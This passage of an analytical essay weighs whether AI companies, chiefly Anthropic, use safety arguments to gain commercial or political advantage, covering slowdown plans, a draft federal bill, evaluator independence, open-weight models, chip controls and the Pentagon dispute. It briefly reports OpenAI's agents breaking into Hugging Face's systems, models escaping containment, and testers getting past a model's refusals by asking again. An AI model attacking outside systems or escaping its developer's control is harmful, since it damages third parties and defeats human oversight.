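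In a cartel, companies usually restrict sales so that prices rise. Amodei proposed restricting how fast models improve, which would leave companies free to sell as much of the existing ones as they liked. They could still profit by spending less on research. Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers, and much of that is research meant to keep it ahead. If every frontier company cut research at once, each would save money without losing customers to a better model. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for rivals to agree to it, but it also means that a company's support for the plan doesn't show that it would give up profit for safety.

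Who would lose depends on how legislators wrote the limit. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of ability and improves by 10 points a month, while a rival company's model scores 70 and improves by 8.

- With no limit, the leader's advantage of 30 points grows by 2 a month.
- If nobody may improve by more than 5 points a month, the advantage stays at 30.
- If the 5-point limit applies only to models that score 100 or more, the rival catches up a little. It reaches 100 after 3.75 months, when the leader is at 118.75, and the advantage then stays at about 19.

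So either limit would hold back a leading company that expects to widen its lead, but protect one that fears being overtaken. Karpf thought a slowdown would be convenient for a company in the lead, and concluded that neither Amodei nor the industry should set the pace. But whether a limit would help Anthropic depends on what the company expected to happen without one, and on details Amodei had not yet proposed.

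Altman backed the idea. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but he expected research to continue and said companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would protect people from criminals who misuse a released model, but it would do little about an accident inside a company, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would also let companies use their best models while nobody else could.

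In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since together they set the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He added that they already had a commercial reason for caution, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits. If they didn't slow down, he said, everyone would know it was a bid for regulatory capture.

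Each company could slow down alone without breaking the law. But Sacks also told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and antitrust law may forbid such an agreement between two competitors. His test of sincerity also can't distinguish a company that is bluffing from one that honestly believes a lone slowdown would only give its rival the lead, because both would refuse. OpenAI said that month that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and in November Anthropic announced a short delay of its own.

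A Townhall column by Erick Erickson addresses the point about lawsuits. Erickson says Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of it, which doesn't affect whether the argument is right. An audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A company that wanted cheap regulation would therefore ask for audits and not mention liability, as the column says Amodei did. This is a good test of whether a company wants cheap regulation. Anthropic says its draft bill would leave liability under state common law in place, which partly answers the criticism.

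In the article carried by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press interviewed former government evaluators about the proposals. Conrad Stosz used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that already tests some companies' models. He said the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency, but were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, said AI testing has no universal standards, unlike aviation or finance. Without standards, a company that picks its own auditor can also influence what counts as passing.

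Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he has an interest in how the rules turn out. His criticism is also a little too broad for Anthropic, whose June proposal allowed a government agency to do the testing. It fits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence better. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A company that signed it gained some goodwill and could still back out with little legal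 risk.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had sent to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises its terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
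- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.
- Companies could pay their own auditors, as long as the pay didn't depend on the results. The auditors would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours.
- The law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents.

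A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". But in June Anthropic had said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* noted.

Much of the harshest criticism of Anthropic's draft bill came from people who want more regulation. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected their reactions and judged that Anthropic's policy team had put its business interests ahead of safety. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the bill would protect people from catastrophe less than existing law does. It seemed to stop states from enforcing orders to suspend a dangerous model, and it made such orders very hard for the federal government to obtain. Alex Bores, the New York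 legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state transparency law, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June proposal and, in places, than existing state laws.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, was kinder, calling the draft pretty reasonable and more than other frontier companies had offered. He liked its rules on auditors' access to information. But the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. It also had no licensing for auditors, and Bullock expected unlicensed auditors to compete for business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

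Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned the June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He added that the company would clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model, and that it was considering how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He also pointed to two additions since the summer, one allowing a court to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally and the other requiring companies to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

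thezvi welcomed the power over internal use but still thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so under those thresholds it would not have counted as a catastrophe. He also objected to Anthropic's opening offer. A company that circulates a draft is telling legislators what it wants, and they will bargain down from there.

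The bill would not have given Anthropic much advantage over its rivals, because OpenAI and Google would have faced the same audits and received the same protection. It looks more like a mild law that replaces a strict one. It would have cost Anthropic money compared with having no law, but it would probably have reduced the company's legal risk compared with the FRONTIER Act plus the laws of California and New York.

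Anthropic also had a less selfish reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. Even Bullock thought that someone who took safety seriously might weaken the shutdown power if they expected a president to abuse it.

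That fear could explain why a judge had to approve a shutdown and why other federal agencies couldn't order one. It can't explain the limits on the states, because no state had suspended Anthropic's models. Cimino's reason for those limits was that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it restrains regulation elsewhere. That may be true, but it better explains why Anthropic might accept such limits at the end of a negotiation than why it offered them at the start.

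Amodei went further in the second part of his essay, in November, proposing mandatory risk assessments, embedded evaluators, limits on the overall pace of development and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to a summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test models, and the government could block internal training as well as release. Licensing the testers would address Bullock's complaint about auditors. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict research that thezvi considers central to Anthropic's business plan, but it wouldn't restrict a start-up that can't yet do such research. That is the reverse of Stigler's pattern, although Anthropic wouldn't necessarily fall behind, because OpenAI would be restricted too. Hot Air nevertheless calls the plan a way to put Anthropic's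 associates in charge of the industry. Whether it would do that depends on who does the evaluating.

### Who pays the advocates and the evaluators?

Some of the largest donors to AI safety work also own part of Anthropic. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round and directs much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at up to 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that share would be worth $7.7 billion. Moskovitz said the shares belonged entirely to the foundation and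 brought him no personal benefit.

He can't spend the money on himself, but a larger stake would still let his foundation give away more, so it has an interest in Anthropic's success. If a strict law cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the foundation could lose about $770 million. But shared funding hasn't made the safety movement obedient to Anthropic. In past years Open Philanthropy gave millions to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, wants to stop AI development. A funder bent on protecting the stake would avoid such groups. Soares also criticized the draft bill, saying it would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened all humanity.

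Evaluators need more independence than advocates do, because legislators would rely on their findings. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. It had only about 35 employees. It accepted free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

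There are indirect financial ties too. Open Philanthropy funded the research group that METR split off from. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

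METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from frontier companies' employees. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, had earlier written that METR was open to gifts from such employees within limits and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's list of donors doesn't include Open Philanthropy, so The American Conservative went too far in stating that Open Philanthropy helps to fund it. METR can truthfully say that no AI company pays it, but it lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with an Anthropic investor.

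METR's contract may matter more than its staff's friendships. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined secrets, and METR can publicly object to what it removes. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish. Other evaluators still have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the sections of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

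Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, under a contract that The American Conservative puts at $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company has also said pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture itself. By Anthropic's own standard, METR is better placed than Accenture. Congress could make both more independent by having a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, so that no company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

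### The money against regulation

Opponents of regulation have at least as much money as its supporters. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments to fight state AI laws and the candidates who support them. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments in AI start-ups gain if regulation stays light, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A year later, OpenAI was endorsing California bills, though its president had helped pay for a campaign against state regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so this doesn't prove that the company was insincere, but legislators trying to judge OpenAI's position have reason to consider both his funding and the company's endorsements.

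Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to promote its views on AI, then took back $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The donation was a far larger commitment than a letter to a governor, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic wanted safety or an advantage, because either aim would justify spending money on elections.

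### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the companies gain from warnings of extinction even if no law follows, because the warnings may distract people from surveillance, fraud and biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how much various risks worried them.

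The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. These results are good evidence against the idea that one fear simply crowds out another.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raises an objection that these experiments don't address. She told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while giving lower priority to present dangers, and that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Survey respondents can worry about many risks at once, but a congressional committee can take up only a few bills and a newspaper can fit only a few stories on its front page. Showing people a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of speeches by chief executives.

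Researchers could test Shoker's claim by counting hearings, bills and news stories about present harms before and after a burst of warnings about extinction, and comparing the change with the trend in countries where the warnings got less attention. Companies' own proposals already offer a little evidence. Amodei's June essay covered catastrophes, job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, the last two being the uses behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The much narrower draft bill would have let the government block a model over cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, but not over the military uses Shoker described.

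## Are safety arguments used to keep AI from rivals, foreign states and the public?

Companies also use safety arguments to influence who may have AI. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that he considers AI a strategic technology because it could reshape geopolitics as much as nuclear weapons did, or more. He imagined a data centre doing the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy and another 10 million to weapons research. He suggested that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

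Power also comes from controlling what other countries need to build AI. At a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, the writer Sebastian Mallaby described the competition in terms of choke points, the parts of the supply chain where someone holds a strong position. Even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips.

Companies have used safety arguments to restrict the publication of models, the sale of chips abroad and governments' use of models. A good test in each case is whether people with nothing to gain from the policy make the same argument for it.

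### GPT-2 and the first withheld model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. It published a much smaller version and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Its authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who had told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

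Critics thought the danger didn't justify the secrecy. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that the best protection against deceptive technology is knowing what it can do. The digital-rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers had to consider misuse before releasing anything.

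By November OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". But until then outsiders had been able to use only the smaller versions, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, so going from that version to the full model added little risk of deception. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

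Profit explains little of this episode. OpenAI wasn't selling a language model in 2019, it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results, and it gave the full model away within nine months. It did get publicity, and its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But according to OpenAI's six-month update, Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute also chose not to release similar large models.

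Keeping a model private began to serve both safety and profit in 2020, when OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet without releasing its parameters. OpenAI said that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Both reasons were true, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered more.

### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a free, open-weight model that came close to the best American models on some tests. The White House was considering bans on particular Chinese models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

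On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to restrict open models. Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that 235 companies had signed by early August. Nearly 200 start-ups warned in a separate appeal that a ban on Chinese open models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic, Constantin reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026).

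Start-ups had just seen how quickly they could lose access to a closed model. Anthropic had suspended its most advanced models in June because the government had ordered it to block foreigners from using them and it couldn't easily screen its users. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for its newest model, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

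Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no models, sets out the misuse argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A company that keeps its model closed can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, it permanently loses those options, and users can remove any safeguards it built in. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again.

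AISI also lists benefits of open models. Users can run them without sending data to the developer, and some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the parameters. The signers of the July letter go further and argue that openness may make AI safer, because more people can find flaws and because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

Critics accuse the closed companies of wanting to get rid of cheap competitors, and the companies certainly have a motive. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 percent in the first half of 2026, Dawn reported. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worried publicly that nobody could finance frontier AI if people mostly used models they didn't pay for, according to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*.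 His argument was about business rather than safety. Ball and OpenAI said he wasn't speaking for the company.

The letter's signers have interests as well. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and many of the signers want to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI signed late. If the Times is right that both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, OpenAI's public position differed from its private one.

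### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models matters to both sides because it shows how much time defenders get before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, and how long a closed company can charge for something its rivals can't yet offer. The research group Epoch AI has measured the gap several times. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have secret questions.

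| Measured by | Type of test | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking skills | About 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability overall | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
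| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private benchmarks probably measure general ability better. Either way, keeping a model closed delays wide access to its abilities by months rather than years. That delay is still useful if hospitals and banks use it to fix their systems.

The price difference helps explain the commercial threat. At list prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

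Open models can now do much more damage than GPT-2 could. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users. This was a test of what the model could do, and neither Epoch AI nor AISI counted real attacks by criminals.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions, but his company depends on open models. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware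 gang can. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Anthropic didn't sign the July letter. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" for a ban on open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition. He also thought this restriction would do nothing to prevent misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

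This counts against the charge that Anthropic invokes danger to remove free competitors. Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained why the danger didn't justify a measure the government was considering, even though the measure would have helped Anthropic. The Times report weakens this evidence, but it describes lobbying for restrictions, which could mean something short of a ban.

Amodei did ask for three other measures: tighter chip controls, mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers). All three would hinder Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it hard to understand why an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books would complain about distillation.

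The testing rule would formally treat open and closed models alike, but an open developer might find the test harder to pass. A closed company whose model fails can add a filter and try again, while users could remove the filter from an open model. This makes the open model more dangerous, but it also gives closed companies a commercial advantage. If a Chinese developer refused the test, the rule would be hard to enforce without banning its model, and Amodei admits that testing would need China's cooperation.

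Papadatos and AISI give independent support to the idea that some models are too dangerous to publish freely. Neither gives a safety reason to stop American companies from using a Chinese model that anyone can already download.

### Chips for China

Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies should use their control of chips to stay ahead in AI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly and block authoritarian states from getting advanced chips or the machines that make them. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* explains that the coalition would also offer autocracies AI's benefits as a reason to stop competing.

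Amodei argued harder for export controls as Chinese models improved. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he wrote that the controls had become "even more existentially important", according to ChinaTalk. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate that December, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A month later, as President Trump moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Amodei called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

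Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Anthropic says Chinese companies have excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the United States blocked those routes, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would release models without proper testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate. In his June essay, Amodei added conditions for joining the coalition. Members would share chips and defend one another, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression, and any country that met the standards could eventually join.

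A longer lead could improve safety if the leader used it to pause. With an 18-month lead, American companies could stop for a year and still be ahead, which they couldn't do with a four-month lead. But export controls meant to lengthen the lead may also make China more hostile. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead divided by the follower's enmity, so controls that doubled both would leave the level of safety unchanged.

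The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects the coalition strategy as harmful to American security. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control AI more capable than people, so whoever wins the race to build it may lose control of it. A Western attempt to win would also give China a strong reason to race. Chip controls don't have to lead to this outcome, because a government could slow its own companies as well as China. Amodei's essays on pacing propose something like this, while his 2024 essay called for democracies to build quickly.

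Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to drop a ban on selling an earlier chip to China by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American designs, according to Phenomenal World (2025). RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that export controls pushed Chinese firms to develop their own supply chains and that selling chips to China is bad only for Anthropic. Anthropic answers that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

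Chinese officials say the United States is protecting its dominance. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security", as quoted in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Experts interviewed by China's state-run Global Times attributed the possible US ban on Chinese models to anxiety over a threatened monopoly, Zhang reported in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026).

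All of these companies have money at stake. If export controls work, Anthropic and OpenAI face weaker Chinese rivals and less competition for scarce chips. Nvidia loses sales, while Huawei gains customers in China who can't buy from Nvidia. The American government also collects a 25 percent surcharge on the H200 chips it lets Nvidia sell to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

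Whatever Anthropic's motives, its argument for American export controls is hard to test. It can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, or blame loopholes and ask for tighter controls if they catch up. Anthropic also cites statements by Chinese AI executives that chip shortages are a main constraint. This is better evidence, because the executives have no obvious reason to help the case for the controls.

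Some supporters of the controls have no stake in Anthropic. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced them, called Trump's decision to loosen them "nuts". He is defending his own record rather than a company's revenue. Brookings reports that Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman think many of these decisions depend on how soon superintelligence will arrive. A one-year lead could be decisive if it is close, but losing the Chinese market may do more harm if it isn't. Forecasts of rapid progress therefore strengthen the case for controls and also make Anthropic look more valuable.

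The case for the coalition has partial independent support. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure and that a coalition would be stronger. This supports pooling resources among allies, but allies can do that without cutting anyone else off.

In November 2026 the government closed one of the routes that Anthropic had complained about. American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace an earlier rule but did not act until November 2026, which let billions of dollars' worth of chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on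 Foreign Relations, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, called the new rule the first good-faith attempt in a year and a half to close loopholes.

Anthropic's influence on the rule is doubtful. Rush Doshi, a former China director at the National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy over Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia the week before. The administration that issued the rule was also fighting Anthropic in court.

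### The Pentagon dispute

The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sells its models to the American government and military, so Anthropic's objection is to the wrong state having powerful AI. The firm says this objection may be good policy but "is not a safety argument". That is too narrow a view of safety, because the same technology can be more dangerous under a government that faces no elections or independent courts. But Anthropic's argument would be hard to take seriously if it let the American government use AI in the ways it fears the Chinese government will.

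The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. He relied on laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage or infiltration, and no American company had publicly received the label before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

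Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had used two separate laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had violated the company's right to free speech, and struck down one designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security tasks, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, regardless of why, and rejected the company's claim of retaliation.

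The rulings conflict on retaliation but concern different laws, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

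One reading is that Anthropic gave up money for its principles. Its executives said the designation could cost it billions of dollars. The two restrictions are also hard to explain as a bid for market power, because competitors could still offer the Pentagon what Anthropic wouldn't. But the restrictions were narrower than a general objection to military AI. Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, and wants to ban only their domestic use.

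The other reading is that a company was claiming a veto over the state. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude, and might disable systems during an operation. The phrase "all lawful uses" strengthens their case, because it leaves the limits to elected legislators. Amodei says current law lets agencies buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. Anthropic, where seven founders hold most of the votes on most company matters, was therefore reserving the right to refuse some uses that Congress allows.

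But refusing to sell is a weaker power than a veto. The Pentagon could look elsewhere, since it had signed AI contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Anthropic would have had something closer to a veto if it were the only supplier, or if it changed Claude after the military came to depend on it. Katsas was concerned about what Anthropic might do, which is a real risk with software that its maker keeps updating. But the Pentagon could have avoided that risk by ending its own contract and telling contractors not to rely on Claude for critical systems.

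Many people with no stake in Anthropic want similar limits. In 2023 António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but it didn't become law. Under these proposals, governments rather than suppliers would set the limits. Amodei also asked Congress in June to close the data loophole and ban autonomous weapons within the United States. If Congress did both, "all lawful uses" would exclude much of what Anthropic had refused to allow.

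## What do people and companies do when belief and interest pull apart?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though this put sales at risk, so the refusal is better evidence of belief than any speech about autonomous weapons. But risking sales is good evidence of belief only if it doesn't also bring large rewards, since a company without the belief might take the same risk to get them.

Suppose an act costs *c* dollars. Anyone who does it gains *g*, perhaps through good publicity, and a believer also values acting on the belief at *b*. A pretender goes ahead only if *g* is more than *c*, and a believer if *g + b* is. The act therefore separates them only when

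*g < c < g + b*

Suppose resigning costs an employee $1 million, and a believer values the act at $2 million while a nonbeliever values only the attention it brings. If that attention is worth $200,000, only the believer resigns. If it is worth $1.5 million, both resign, and outsiders can't tell from the resignations which one is the believer.

The same financial loss also hurts a rich person less. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 at 75 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had sold his company to Google a decade earlier for $44 million. He may be entirely sincere, but his resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be from a 27-year-old who needed the salary.

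Someone who makes even a ruinous sacrifice for a belief is convinced of it but may still be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, so staff who left could sell only in sales that the company organised, and its documents also allowed it to exclude former staff from those sales.

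Kokotajlo refused to sign. His stake was worth about $1.7 million, which he said was around 85 percent of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox that May. Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Altman had signed them, though he may have done so without reading them closely. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

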